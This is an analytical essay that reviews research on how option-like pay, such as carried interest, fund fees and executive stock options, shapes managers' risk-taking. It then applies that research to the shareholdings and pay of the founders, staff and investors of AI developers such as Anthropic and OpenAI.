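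Over a long horizon, performance fees may hardly change a manager's attitude to risk. In *The Incentives of Hedge Fund Fees and High-Water Marks*, Paolo Guasoni and Jan Obłój found that a manager who earns these fees invests like an owner with slightly different risk aversion. With a 20% performance fee, the owner's risk aversion would be 0.8γ + 0.2, where γ is the manager's own risk aversion and logarithmic utility has a γ of 1. A cautious manager with a γ of 3 therefore invests like an owner with a γ of 2.6, and a bold manager with a γ of 0.5 invests like an owner with a γ of 0.6.

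*Robust Portfolios and Weak Incentives in Long-Run Investments* (2013) applies the same reasoning to pay that is proportional to a power of the fund's value. If the power is 1.5, the payoff is convex, but a manager whose risk aversion γ is 3 becomes more cautious and acts as if γ were 4. Only managers with a γ below 1 become bolder, and most people's γ is higher than that.

Carry in a private fund lies between these cases. The fund has a limited life, so its carry resembles Carpenter's single option, but a GP who hopes to raise another fund also has future income to protect.

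### How pooling deals restrains the GP

A GP that has already made a profit has something to lose. Axelson, Strömberg and Weisbach (2007) built a model of private equity around this point in *Why are Buyouts Levered*. In the model, a GP with no money of its own finds one possible deal in each of two periods. The GP can tell whether a deal is good, but investors can't.

Suppose each deal costs $100 million. A good deal always returns $150 million. A bad one has a 40% chance of returning $150 million and otherwise returns nothing, so it loses $40 million on average. If the GP borrows separately for each deal, it earns nothing by turning down a bad deal but might make a profit by taking it. It therefore takes every deal that lenders will fund.

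Now suppose investors put $200 million into a single fund. The GP has made one good deal, and the next one it finds is bad. The table (in millions of dollars) compares 20% carry with an arrangement in which investors hold only debt. Under that arrangement, investors are owed $240 million and the GP keeps the rest.

| | Turn the deal down | Take it: success (40%) | Take it: failure (60%) | Take it: average |
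|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund's final value | 250 | 300 | 150 | 210 |
| GP's 20% carry | 10 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| GP's receipts if investors hold only debt | 10 | 60 | 0 | 24 |

A GP with carry turns the bad deal down because failure would wipe out the $10 million it has already earned, whereas a GP funded by debt alone takes it. Axelson and colleagues argue that debt gives a GP a stronger reason to shift risk than any other form of funding, because it leaves the GP with a call option on the whole fund. In their model, the best contract gives investors debt plus a share of the profit, and the GP's part looks much like carry. In that sense, carry is a remedy for risk-shifting, but only if deals are pooled. With deal-by-deal carry and no reliable clawback, the GP would keep its $10 million even if the bad deal failed.

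Pooling also doesn't help if the GP has earned nothing so far. Suppose the first deal was bad and the GP turned it down, so the fund still holds $200 million in cash. If the second deal is bad too, the GP gets no carry by turning it down, but has a 40% chance of $10 million by taking it. Axelson and colleagues expect a GP with unspent money near the end of a fund's investment period to "go for broke" in this way.

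Their solution is to give the fund only part of the money for each deal, so the GP must borrow the rest from a bank. Banks refuse to lend when good deals are scarce, which prevents the GP from gambling then. But they lend freely during a boom, so some bad deals still go ahead. In a recession, some good deals fail to find funding.

### When investors want the risk

The arguments so far assume that investors would prefer less risk than the manager. *Private Equity Incentive Contracting and Fund Leverage Choice When Investors Target Returns* (Riddiough, 2019) considers LPs who want more risk. Many public pension funds lack the assets to cover the pensions they owe, and Riddiough assumes that such investors aim for a target return with little regard for risk.

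A hurdle can push the GP toward that target. Suppose a fund's assets earn 8% a year and it can borrow at 5%. Without debt, it can't reach an 11% hurdle. With one dollar of debt per dollar of equity, it earns 11% on its equity, and with two dollars it earns 14%. In Riddiough's fuller model, each hurdle rate corresponds to exactly one level of borrowing. LPs work out how much debt would meet their target, then set the hurdle that will lead the GP to choose that amount. The management fee and the GP's percentage of profits only need to make total pay high enough for the GP to accept the job.

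The model also includes the costs of financial distress, such as the losses when a lender has to seize and resell a company's assets. If these costs are large relative to the GP's skill, extra debt eventually reduces returns, and the GP cannot reach some targets.

If Riddiough is right, a GP that borrows heavily may be doing what its LPs intended. Riddiough worries instead about the pensioners and taxpayers who would have to make up for failed investments. The model shows that carry could be used to encourage heavy borrowing, but not that LPs choose hurdles for that purpose.

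### When to expect more risk

A one-sided payoff is most likely to make a manager seek risk under these conditions:

- The asset is worth less than the strike price, or not much more. A manager whose option is far in the money has gains to protect, although a gamble with a small chance of total failure may still be attractive.
- The manager has little wealth at stake. Savings invested in the fund, and fees or a salary that would end with failure, all encourage caution. Jensen and Meckling noted that managers whose skills are specific to one company may avoid a risk of bankruptcy that its shareholders would welcome.
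- The payoff has a fixed date, and that date is near. A manager who is below the strike with years to go can hope to recover without an extreme gamble.
- The manager does not need the same investors again. Studies that Riddiough reviews found that the income GPs can expect from future funds, which depends partly on how the current one performs, matters more to them than their pay from the current fund. This encourages caution only if failure would make it harder to raise money, and a GP who needs an outstanding result to attract investors may gamble to get one.
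- The manager is free to choose the level of risk. A trader can double a portfolio's volatility in an afternoon, while the owner of a half-built factory has few ways to change its risk. Contracts can narrow the choice further. In the model of Axelson and colleagues, investors must forbid the GP to buy listed shares or options, because otherwise people with no skill would raise funds just to gamble with them.

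## What managers with option-like pay have done

In theory, option-like pay could lead a manager to take more risk, less risk or about the same. This is hard to test in private funds because nearly all GPs get the same share of profits. *Pay for Performance from Future Fund Flows* (Chung, Sensoy and colleagues, 2011) cites a sample of 910 funds in which carry was exactly 20% at 97% of buyout funds and 89% of venture funds. Researchers can't compare GPs who have high carry with GPs who have low carry, so they have looked at when GPs collect carry, what GPs do after a good or bad start, and how much of their own money GPs have in the fund. There are better tests for company executives, whose option grants vary a great deal.

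### When venture GPs collect their carry

Deal-by-deal carry works much like a separate option on each company, so it should reward risk more than whole-fund carry. *Paying for Performance in Private Equity* (Hüther, Robinson and colleagues, 2017) compared 60 US venture funds that had deal-by-deal carry with 25 that had whole-fund carry, all raised between 1992 and 2005. One large investor supplied the contracts and the cash flows for all 3,552 companies the funds had backed.

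The deal-by-deal funds made riskier investments throughout their lives. The whole-fund GPs began cautiously, but their investments became much riskier as their funds aged. None of them had reached the point of earning carry by the end of the investment period. Option theory would therefore predict the late rise in risk, since these managers were below the strike price and running out of time.

LPs did better in the deal-by-deal funds, which took more risk. Measured against the stock market, these funds returned about $1.24 in present value for each dollar invested, compared with $0.82 for whole-fund ones, and LPs were still ahead after fees. A few very large successes produce much of the return in venture capital, so a GP who avoids risk may miss them. The best whole-fund result was about 2.5 times the money invested, while some deal-by-deal funds returned more than 3.5 times.

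The contract may not have caused these differences, because GPs with good records can demand deal-by-deal terms. When Hüther and colleagues matched funds on experience, past returns and other characteristics, about three-quarters of the gap in returns before fees remained. They acknowledge that some GPs may have been better in ways the investor's files did not record. Their evidence on risk is an unmatched comparison of the two groups over time, and one group has only 25 funds.

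### After a good or bad start

The whole-fund GPs also sold an unusual number of companies between the 16th and 18th quarters of a fund's life, about when a GP needs to raise its next fund. They mostly sold their successful investments, presumably to show investors profits. The need to raise another fund may also affect how much risk GPs take.

*The Investment Behavior of Buyout Funds* (Ljungqvist, Richardson and Wolfenzon, 2007) examined 207 buyout funds started between 1981 and 2000, which together bought 2,274 companies. It measured a fund's risk in each year of its life by how widely the returns on that year's purchases varied. Among funds raised by 1993, which had the most complete results, this measure was nearly one standard deviation higher for first-time funds than for others.

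Funds that had sold more companies or returned more money to LPs in their first five years made safer purchases in the next five. The number of sales had a stronger effect on first-time funds.

Differences in carry can't easily explain why first-time funds take more risk, since new and established GPs nearly all earn 20% of profits. Ljungqvist and colleagues argue that a new GP needs an impressive result to raise a second fund, and so may choose a riskier deal even if its expected return is lower.

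Suppose a GP has a new $100 million fund with no hurdle. Safe deals would return $130 million, while risky ones would return $90 million or $160 million with equal chances. The risky deals return $5 million less on average, but the GP's expected carry is $6 million either way. If LPs will back a second fund only when the first returns at least $150 million, only the risky deals can secure one, and they have an even chance of doing so. If LPs require only $125 million, the safe deals guarantee a second fund, while the risky deals still give the GP only an even chance of one.

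Returns can also vary widely because a GP is inexperienced and chooses badly. Giot, Hege and Schwienbacher (2014) favour this explanation in *Are novice private equity funds risk-takers?* They found that novice GPs invested more slowly than experienced ones, which they consider inconsistent with excessive risk-taking. Outside buyouts, novices did make larger investments relative to fund size, which could be a sign of gambling. But their investments grew after a first successful sale, when a GP who had gambled to build a reputation would have had a reason to stop. Novices did worst on large investments made early, as one would expect if they were still learning.

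Maxwell's *Strategic Capital Deployment in Private Equity*, presented as a conference poster in 2026, tries to separate a GP's response to early results from the GP's skill by using changes in early performance that are unrelated to skill or the choice of deals. GPs with early success chose less risky investments while raising their next fund, and those later investments performed worse. GPs with poor early results took more risk. The GPs with early success still had better results over the whole life of the fund and raised their next fund sooner.

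Maxwell's poster gives the direction of these changes but not their size. It also reports that early winners later invested in fewer industries, which on its own would make a fund riskier. Still, its main result agrees with that of Ljungqvist and colleagues, and its method addresses the most obvious objection to their study.

### What the next fund is worth

Chung and colleagues estimated how much the prospect of future funds adds to a GP's incentives. They used data on buyout, venture and real estate funds from 1969 to 2009 to measure how a fund's performance affected the GP's chance of raising another fund and that fund's size. They then calculated what an extra percentage point of yearly return would be worth to the GP.

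For an average first buyout fund of $417.5 million, the extra point was worth $3.32 million in carry. It also added $4.27 million to the present value of the GP's expected income from later funds if the GP could raise up to three more, or $7.81 million if it could raise up to five. The gain from later funds was 1.29 to 2.35 times the gain in carry.

The ratio varies with the type of fund and the GP's experience. The table assumes that the GP could raise up to five more funds.

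| Current fund | Buyout | Real estate | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP's first | 2.35 | 1.96 | 0.44 |
| GP's second | 2.10 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| GP's third | 1.75 | 1.12 | 0.18 |

The ratio falls because investors learn less from each new result once they know a GP well. It is lowest for venture GPs, partly because luck has a large effect on venture returns, so investors learn little about skill from one fund. Buyout GPs can also invest much more money when investors offer it.

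These figures depend on assumptions about discount rates and the income from future funds, part of which Chung and colleagues took from Metrick and Yasuda's simulations. They measure how much a GP gains from better performance, not how much risk it takes.

### Pay terms and the GP's own money

Robinson and Sensoy found little sign in their 837 funds that more generous terms for GPs left LPs with lower returns, as they might if carry and fees led GPs to take risks that harmed investors. Funds with higher management fees did no worse after fees, and buyout funds in which the GP had a small stake did better than others. Buyout funds with unusually high carry also did somewhat better. High-carry venture funds did worse, though this result was weak except among large funds and those raised during booms.

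Robinson and Sensoy suggest that better managers charge higher fees and make up for them with higher returns. If so, comparing funds could hide a harmful effect of the contract, because the funds with the most generous terms for managers would also have the most skilled managers.

They found clearer evidence of incentives in the timing of payments. Distributions to LPs clustered at and just after the date when the GP could start to collect carry. Selling a company at that point gives the GP its carry immediately and avoids the risk that the company will lose value, even if waiting would have been better for LPs. In about a third of funds, the management fee later switches to a percentage of the money still invested, and GPs with such terms tended to hold investments longer. GPs therefore respond to the details of their contracts, but selling early to secure carry reduces risk.

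A GP's own stake might also affect its choices, depending on how much of its wealth the stake represents. In *Ownership, Wealth, and Risk Taking*, Thorburn, Bienz and Walz (2019) used Norway's public tax records to measure this. They studied 62 Norwegian companies that 20 funds bought between 2000 and 2010. The partners' stake in their fund averaged 93% of their taxable wealth, with a median of 48%.

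The next table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in the stake relative to the wealth of the GP's investment staff. Beta measures how strongly an investment's value moves with the stock market. Asset beta leaves out the effect of debt, while equity beta includes it.

| | Average company | With the larger stake |
|---|---|---|
| Asset beta | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Debt as a share of assets | 62% | 71% |
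| Equity beta | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Share of the fund invested in the company | 10% | 6% |

GPs with more to lose chose safer businesses and spread their money more widely. They borrowed more, but their investments were less risky overall. The size of a GP's stake, in dollars or as a percentage of the fund, had no significant effect on any of these measures.

The result was different when Thorburn and colleagues measured risk by the volatility of daily share returns. A larger stake in dollars or as a percentage then predicted lower risk, but a larger stake relative to wealth did not. Because the companies were private, both volatility and beta were estimated from similar listed companies. The 20 funds also belonged to only 11 GPs, so the estimates are rough.

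### Phalippou's proposal

Ludovic Phalippou, who produced the estimate of total carry cited earlier, argues that carry fails to align GPs with their investors. Institutional Investor's *Private Equity Firms Should Adjust Carried Interest Contracts, Research Shows* describes the argument. When a GP buys a company, it expects the company's executives, who are the first to lose if the plan fails, to put much of their own wealth into the deal. Under the GP's contract with its LPs, however, the GP loses at the same rate as the LPs on its own stake but earns a higher rate of return when the fund succeeds.

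Phalippou proposes that GPs accept a first loss, meaning they would bear losses before the LPs do. The GP's share of proceeds during the catch-up would also fall from 100% to 55.5%.

The first loss matters much more for risk-taking. In the earlier example of a $100 million fund with an 8% hurdle, the GP chooses after five years between a certain $150 million and an even chance of $60 million or $240 million. The smaller catch-up share reduces carry on the safe plan from $3.1 million to $1.7 million. Average carry on the gamble stays at $14 million, because $240 million is still well past the end of the catch-up, so the smaller share makes the gamble slightly more attractive. To stop a GP who is indifferent to risk from preferring the gamble, the first loss would have to cover about $24.6 million of the $40 million that LPs lose when it fails. Few GPs could pay that much, though a smaller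 first loss would deter a GP who dislikes risk.

The smaller share would have the advantage of softening the drop in the GP's share at the end of the catch-up, so the GP would have less reason to avoid risk at that point or to sell a company early to secure its carry.

The usual reply to Phalippou is that GPs have reputations to protect. *Rewarding risk-taking or skill?* (Buchner and Wagner, 2017) presents a model in which GPs have an incentive to take excessive risk if they care only about income from the current fund. Skilled GPs have a reason to reduce risk once they also consider income from later funds. Because this effect depends on skill, the model gives LPs less reassurance about a GP with poor prospects.

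Individual managers have reputations too. *Size, Returns, and Value* (Braun, Dorau and colleagues, 2026) linked deals to the people who ran them and found that skilled managers received more capital to invest and had better careers. This gives managers a reason to perform well, though not necessarily to avoid risk. The evidence on early winners and losers suggests that reputation discourages risk-taking by GPs who are ahead and can encourage it among those who are behind. Reputation is also a weaker incentive for venture GPs. Chung and colleagues found that future funds are worth less than half as much to them as carry.

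### Mutual funds and hedge funds

Mutual fund managers usually charge a flat percentage of assets, but investors put a lot of money into each year's best funds and are slower to leave the worst ones. A manager's income is therefore convex in the fund's returns, even without a share of profits.

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested whether option-like pay leads managers who are behind to take more risk. They used monthly returns from 334 growth-oriented US mutual funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year increased their volatility over the rest of the year more than funds that were ahead.

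Half a year contains six monthly returns, which is very few for estimating volatility. When Jeffrey Busse repeated the test with daily returns in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2001), the effect disappeared.

The average may also hide two opposite responses. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives, and Managerial Risk Taking*, found that managers who were behind at mid-year reduced risk when they were more likely to lose their jobs, and increased it to catch up when their jobs were safer.

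Hedge fund managers have a more explicit option, since they take a share of profits. *Tournament Behavior in Hedge Funds* (Aragon and Nanda, 2012) found that managers tended to raise risk after poor performance. The tendency was weaker in funds with a high-water mark, in funds unlikely to close soon, and among managers with their own money at stake. This agrees with Panageas and Westerfield's theory that an option encourages gambling mainly when the manager has a short horizon. However, hedge funds choose whether to report to the databases researchers use, so a failing fund may stop reporting before its worst losses appear.

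The threat of failure seems to lead mutual fund managers to take less risk and hedge fund managers to take more. A mutual fund manager can often keep their job by not doing much worse than other managers. A hedge fund manager whose fund is about to close has little future income to protect, and a large gain may be the only way to save the fund.

### Company executives

US companies must disclose how many options their top executives receive, so researchers can measure this pay precisely. But a company that plans to take risks may deliberately give its chief executive more options, so a link between options and risk doesn't show which caused the other.

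Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, avoided this problem by studying companies that plan grants several years ahead. When one plan ends and another begins, grants often jump, on a date set years before. Some plans fix the number of options in each grant and others fix their value, so a general rise in share prices increases the value of grants only under the first type. Neither the date of a jump nor a general rise in share prices depends on how much risk the company wants to take that year.

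In "Swinging for the Fences", Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend found that a 10% increase in the value of executives' new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%. Volatility of 40% a year, for example, would rise to between 41.1% and 41.7%. Most of the increase came from extra borrowing. The estimate applies to grants of about the usual size at companies with multi-year option plans, and executives might respond differently to a much larger change.

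*Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking* (Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, 2012) examines a large reduction in the use of options. Before 2005, most US companies could grant ordinary options without deducting their value from reported profits. A new accounting rule, FAS 123R, ended this advantage without changing what the options were worth to executives. Companies sharply cut their use of options, but Hayes and colleagues found little evidence that they then chose less risky investments or less risky financing.

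Other changes could have hidden a moderate effect in this test, because the rule affected listed companies at about the same time and the financial crisis followed soon afterwards. Many companies also replaced options with other awards, and an award of shares that depends on meeting a profit target has an option-like payoff too.

In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Fahlenbrach and Stulz compared chief executives' pay and shareholdings before the 2008 crisis with how their banks performed during it. Banks that had given their chief executives more options did not do worse, although bank pay before the crisis is often cited as an example of pay that encouraged recklessness. There was some evidence that banks did worse when their chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders' interests. The chief executives had not sold their shares before the crisis,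 and they lost very large sums.

These executives more likely misjudged the danger than knowingly gambled with other people's money, since knowing the danger would have given them good reason to sell their shares first. Shareholders may also have wanted the risk, because shares in a heavily indebted bank resemble a call option. The study compares pay with results in a single crisis, so it can't show how each bank would have behaved under a different contract.

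### How large the effect is

The findings differ partly because some managers had more freedom to adjust risk than others. A chief executive can borrow more within months, but changing the company's main business takes years. GPs can choose riskier companies only while they still have money to invest.

The incentive to take risk also depends on how the asset's value compares with the option's strike price. The new options in Shue and Townsend's study had a strike price equal to the current share price, where a wider range of outcomes adds a lot to an option's value. With carry, the fund's value often ends up far above the strike. In Phalippou's data, carry was 18% of investors' profits, close to the average contractual rate of 19%, which suggests that large losses in some funds seldom accompanied large gains in others.

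These differences do not fully explain why Shue and Townsend found an effect while Hayes and colleagues, who also looked at borrowing, found little change. Shue and Townsend's design deserves more weight because the timing of the grants varied between companies, whereas the accounting rule affected all companies at once. Their estimate is the best available for people whose pay is known exactly, and it implies that ordinary changes in option pay have a real but modest effect on risk-taking.

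The evidence on fund managers doesn't justify a larger estimate for carry. In private equity, the biggest difference is between first-time and established buyout funds, even though both earn the same carry. Hüther and colleagues came closer to testing convex pay by comparing venture contracts, but they could not rule out differences between the GPs.

This is a reason to expect option-like pay to add somewhat to AI developers' financial risk, and to look for other causes when a developer takes a very large gamble. It is weaker evidence about harm to third parties, because the executives in Shue and Townsend's study raised risk mostly by borrowing, which can make a company's shares more volatile without making its products more dangerous.

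## What investors, founders and staff of AI developers stand to gain and lose

Option-like pay can add to an AI developer's financial risk only if someone there holds an option-like claim that isn't already far in the money. Outside investors paid cash for their shares, while founders and staff mostly received theirs for work. Suppliers of computing power are owed fixed payments, which can turn the shareholders' claim into an option.

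### Preferred stock and the common stock beneath it

Investors in a private technology company usually buy convertible preferred stock. If the company closes or is sold, the stock's liquidation preference lets them recover their money before holders of common stock receive anything. They can also give up the preference and convert their shares into common stock. With a simple preference, they take whichever is worth more.

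Suppose an investor pays $10 billion for 10% of a company, and the founders and staff hold the other 90% as common stock. A sale would divide the proceeds as follows (in billions of dollars).

| Company's value | Investor receives | Common stock receives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 200 | 20 | 180 |

If V is the company's value, the common stock receives

max(V − 10, 0) − 10% × max(V − 100, 0)

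The founders and staff own a call on the company with a strike price of 10. They have also sold the investor a tenth of a call with a strike price of 100, because the investor gains by converting when the company is worth more than that. A GP with a full catch-up likewise owns one call and has sold a smaller one, so common stock that ranks below a liquidation preference is the closest match to carry inside an AI developer.

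Common stockholders have a strong incentive to gamble when the company is worth little more than the investor's $10 billion preference. If the company is worth $12 billion for certain, the common stock receives $2 billion. A gamble with equal odds of $2 billion and $22 billion raises the common stock's average payoff to $6 billion and lowers the investor's from $10 billion to $6 billion. If the company is worth $200 billion, a gamble with equal odds of $150 billion and $250 billion changes neither average payoff.

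The investor's appetite for risk also changes with the company's value. At a value of $50 billion, the investor is sure to receive $10 billion and would lose on average from a gamble between $5 billion and $95 billion. At $100 billion, where conversion starts to pay, the investor would gain on average from a gamble between $50 billion and $150 billion, because the liquidation preference guarantees $10 billion in the bad case. Preferred stock therefore gives investors an option of their own, although they paid for it.

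### Why the option fades

The common stock's strike price is roughly the total investors have put in. As a company's value rises far above that total, the common stock comes to behave almost like a plain share of the company.

Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its public offering, by Mowshowitz's count, and investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026. Even if every dollar raised carried a simple preference, the company was worth nearly seven times the strike price, so the option gives common shareholders little incentive to take more risk. Under the Black-Scholes formula, with two years to a sale and a risk-free rate of 5%, raising the company's volatility from 60% to 90% would increase the value of its common stock by about 1%. The same change would add about 12% for a company worth only twice its preferences. Accounting for the investors' right to convert would make both figures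 smaller.

A large public offering normally ends the preference, because the preferred stock converts into common stock. Anthropic's last private investors held theirs only briefly. They paid the equivalent of $58.90 per common share in May and June, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and were 41% ahead at the November offering price of $83.

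Anthropic now has two classes of stock with economic rights, Class A and Class N, and three classes that carry votes but no economic rights. Class A and Class N differ only in voting and conversion rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A founder's share therefore gains or loses as much as a pension fund's share when the company's value changes.

Convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, helped finance Anthropic's early growth. Like preferred stock, they limit the holder's losses and give the holder a share of any gain. As Anthropic's value rose, the shares it owed the noteholders became more valuable, so it had to record an $80 billion loss even though it had paid out no cash. Mowshowitz treats those notes as already converted in practice.

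Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to Anthropic. The loans did not convert into shares because that would have taken Amazon above a 12% limit on its ownership, as Zinner explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). When the loans fall due, Amazon can demand cash or deduct the amount from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial contracts.

### What Anthropic's offering raised

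Published figures for the offering differ because the total grew after Anthropic set the price. The first 980 million shares sold for $83 each, or about $81 billion. The banks managing the sale then used their option to buy 147 million more, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this before costs, and existing shareholders who sold some of their stock received the rest (Anthropic, 2026). AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

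The valuation of about $1.5 trillion counts all the shares that exist or that Anthropic has promised. The more exact figure is $1.49 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*).

The buyers have no preference to protect them. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 on 23 November, the third day of trading (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). Someone who bought at the opening price had lost 21% by then.

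### Anthropic's founders

Each of the seven co-founders held between 232 million and 244 million shares before the offering, or about 1.4% of the company. At $83, 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion. The founders together sold 23.6 million shares in the offering, for an average of $280 million per founder. They kept more than 98% of their shares, so the fall in the share price over those first three days cost each of them about $5.7 billion on paper.

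Lichtenberg counts 2,185,400 options for each founder, less than 1% of the founder's total holding, and 639,500 restricted stock units (RSUs), which turn into ordinary shares if the holder stays at the company long enough. The founders therefore gain or lose almost in proportion to the share price. Like the GP, they put in little cash at the start, but they now have a great deal to lose.

Their newer awards change this only slightly. Gerut (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that in February 2026 Anthropic gave Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president, about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million RSUs each. Each received another 537,000 RSUs in July. If the company were worth $2 trillion, Gerut estimates that these awards would be worth about $505 million per person. The shares they already own would be worth more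 than $28 billion each.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would have been worth $112 billion at the offering price. But the company describes the pledges in its prospectus as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided who will receive the money or when.

A founder who honours the pledge keeps a fifth of the value of the shares, the same fraction that a GP takes as carry. But the GP's fifth starts only above the hurdle, while the founder's applies from the first dollar, so every loss reduces it. The pledge cuts the founder's gains and losses by the same proportion, so it doesn't create the convex payoff that rewards risk-taking.

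The pledge might still affect how cautious the founders are. In Ross's formula, a founder who keeps a fraction k of a stake in a company worth V has risk aversion A(kV) × k, because the payoff kV is a straight line and has no curvature. With logarithmic utility, however, A(w) is 1/w, so the k cancels and leaves 1/V. A founder with no other wealth would find an even chance of the company gaining or losing half its value as bad as a certain loss of 13%, or about $2.7 billion on $20 billion of shares. A founder who expected to keep only a fifth of the shares would also find the gamble as bad as a certain 13% loss.

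That calculation counts only the money a founder keeps. A founder who also cares about the donations, and thinks the last billion donated would do as much good as the first, would be close to neutral about fair gambles with the donated part. The pledge could make such a founder more willing to take risks than most people with $20 billion in one company, but not eager for risk for its own sake.

The founders must also hold most of their remaining shares for up to a year after the prospectus, though they can sell some after about six months. This keeps their wealth concentrated in Anthropic, which gives them a reason to be cautious.

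### Staff and the Public Benefit Fund

How much staff stand to gain or lose depends largely on whether they hold RSUs or options, and on when they received the options. The table compares the value, in thousands of dollars, of three awards covering 10,000 shares each, at a share price of $83 and after a fair gamble that moves the price to $41.50 or $124.50. The strike prices are hypothetical.

| Award | At $83 | At $41.50 | At $124.50 | Average after gamble |
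|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSUs | 830 | 415 | 1,245 | 830 |
| Options with a $5 strike price | 780 | 365 | 1,195 | 780 |
| Options with an $83 strike price | 0 | 0 | 415 | 207.5 |

Only the newest options reward the gamble. They resemble the grants that Shue and Townsend studied, which led executives to take modestly more risk. Someone who joined a small developer years ago may hold options that once strongly rewarded risk but now behave like shares. Before a public offering, investors' liquidation preferences also rank ahead of all these awards, so even RSUs work like options when a company is worth little more than it has raised.

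About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme for donating shares. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee, and one for each pledged by a newer employee. The value of the donations rises and falls in proportion to the share price, so they don't create an option either.

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company set up in October 2026 for charitable giving, has a more convex payoff than the founders do. It began with 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company. Canelakes explains that the board may give the fund another 2% stake each time the company's value rises by 50% from a set baseline, reportedly the offering price. From that baseline, the first additional grant could come at about $124.50 a share, when 2% of the company would be worth roughly $45 billion.

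This works like tiered carry. The other shareholders pay for it through dilution, so their payoff flattens a little at each step. But the fund is a wholly owned subsidiary, so it cannot choose Anthropic's risks the way a general partner chooses the risks an investment fund takes.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once limited its investors' gains but not their losses. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a company in 2019 to raise money. The first investors in that company could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors. Any returns above the limits belonged to the nonprofit.

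An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive no more than $1 billion. If S is what the stake would be worth without a cap and C is the cap, the investor receives

S − max(S − C, 0)

In effect, the investor owned ordinary shares and had sold the nonprofit a call option with a strike price of C. The nonprofit therefore held the most option-like claim on OpenAI's profits, and that claim would pay out only if OpenAI was enormously successful.

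Selling a call makes an owner more cautious about financial risk near the strike price. Suppose a company is certain to be worth $100 billion, and its owners can receive at most that amount, with any excess going to the nonprofit. Swapping that certainty for an equal chance of $50 billion or $150 billion would cut the owners' average to $75 billion and give the nonprofit an average of $25 billion. Far below the cap, the owners' payoff rises one for one with the company's value, so the cap has little effect on their choices. Far above it, they are indifferent to any gamble that can't take the company below the cap.

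The same cap might make owners less willing to pay for safety, since they have less to lose if a very successful company destroys itself. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of being worth $50 billion and a 10% chance of being worth $1 trillion. In the $1 trillion case, there is a one-in-ten chance that an accident destroys the company. A $2 billion precaution taken now would remove that danger. The table gives average receipts in billions of dollars.

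| | Without the precaution | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners with no cap | 135 | 143 | +8 |
| Owners with a cap of 100 | 54 | 53.2 | −0.8 |
| Nonprofit above the cap | 81 | 89.8 | +8.8 |

Capped owners would refuse to pay for the precaution, although owners without a cap would pay for it. The company will probably end up below the cap, so capped owners would bear most of the cost, while most of the benefit would go to the nonprofit.

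The argument fails if the company is already worth far more than the cap. Suppose it will be worth $1 trillion unless an accident with a 1% probability destroys it, and preventing the accident costs $15 billion. Uncapped owners would refuse, because the precaution saves them only $10 billion on average. Owners capped at $100 billion would accept, because the precaution raises their average payout from $99 billion to $100 billion and the nonprofit pays the full cost.

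A cap therefore discourages spending on safety when a company must pay for it long before it succeeds and the danger arises only after it succeeds. Young AI developers fit this description fairly well. Neither example counts harm to third parties, for which owners have limited liability with or without a cap.

### OpenAI after the conversion

In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also weigh a public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. The conversion removed the cap on investors' gains and gave the foundation a share of the company's entire value, including the part below the old cap.

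The foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares from the company. Under the terms OpenAI announced, it pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the conversion, so a tenfold rise in the share price implies a value of at least $5 trillion. OpenAI did not say how many shares the warrant covers.

The warrant is an option whose value depends heavily on volatility. This example assumes that it delivers each share free if the price is above the threshold at the end of the 15 years. With a risk-free rate of 5%, the Black-Scholes method values each promised share at 13% of an ordinary share if volatility is 25%, and at 57% if volatility is 50%. A foundation that cared only about its wealth would therefore gain from a wider range of outcomes. But if the foundation dislikes risk, its 26% stake gives it a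 reason to avoid gambles, because a failed one could destroy money it would otherwise have for its charitable work.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and a reported $11 billion in November, and Deutscher expects up to $9 billion more in the latest round. Once the new money is subtracted from the $1.25 trillion valuation, the share price is at most a little over twice its level at the conversion, so the warrant is still far out of the money. The $133 billion invested in 2026 is about a tenth of the valuation, so if those investors have simple preferences, the common stock that ranks below them is well in the money.

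Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, received no shares in the conversion. A chief executive without shares or options gains nothing directly when the company's value rises, so neither the payoff from carried interest nor the payoff from ordinary shares would explain the risks they take.

### Computing contracts as debt

Shareholders have a direct reason to shift risk onto creditors, as Jensen and Meckling described, when their company owes fixed sums it might be unable to pay. Anthropic has little ordinary debt. The Associated Press's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) puts the debt at $6.2 billion, the same amount as the loans from Amazon. Anthropic has promised to spend far more than that on computing power.

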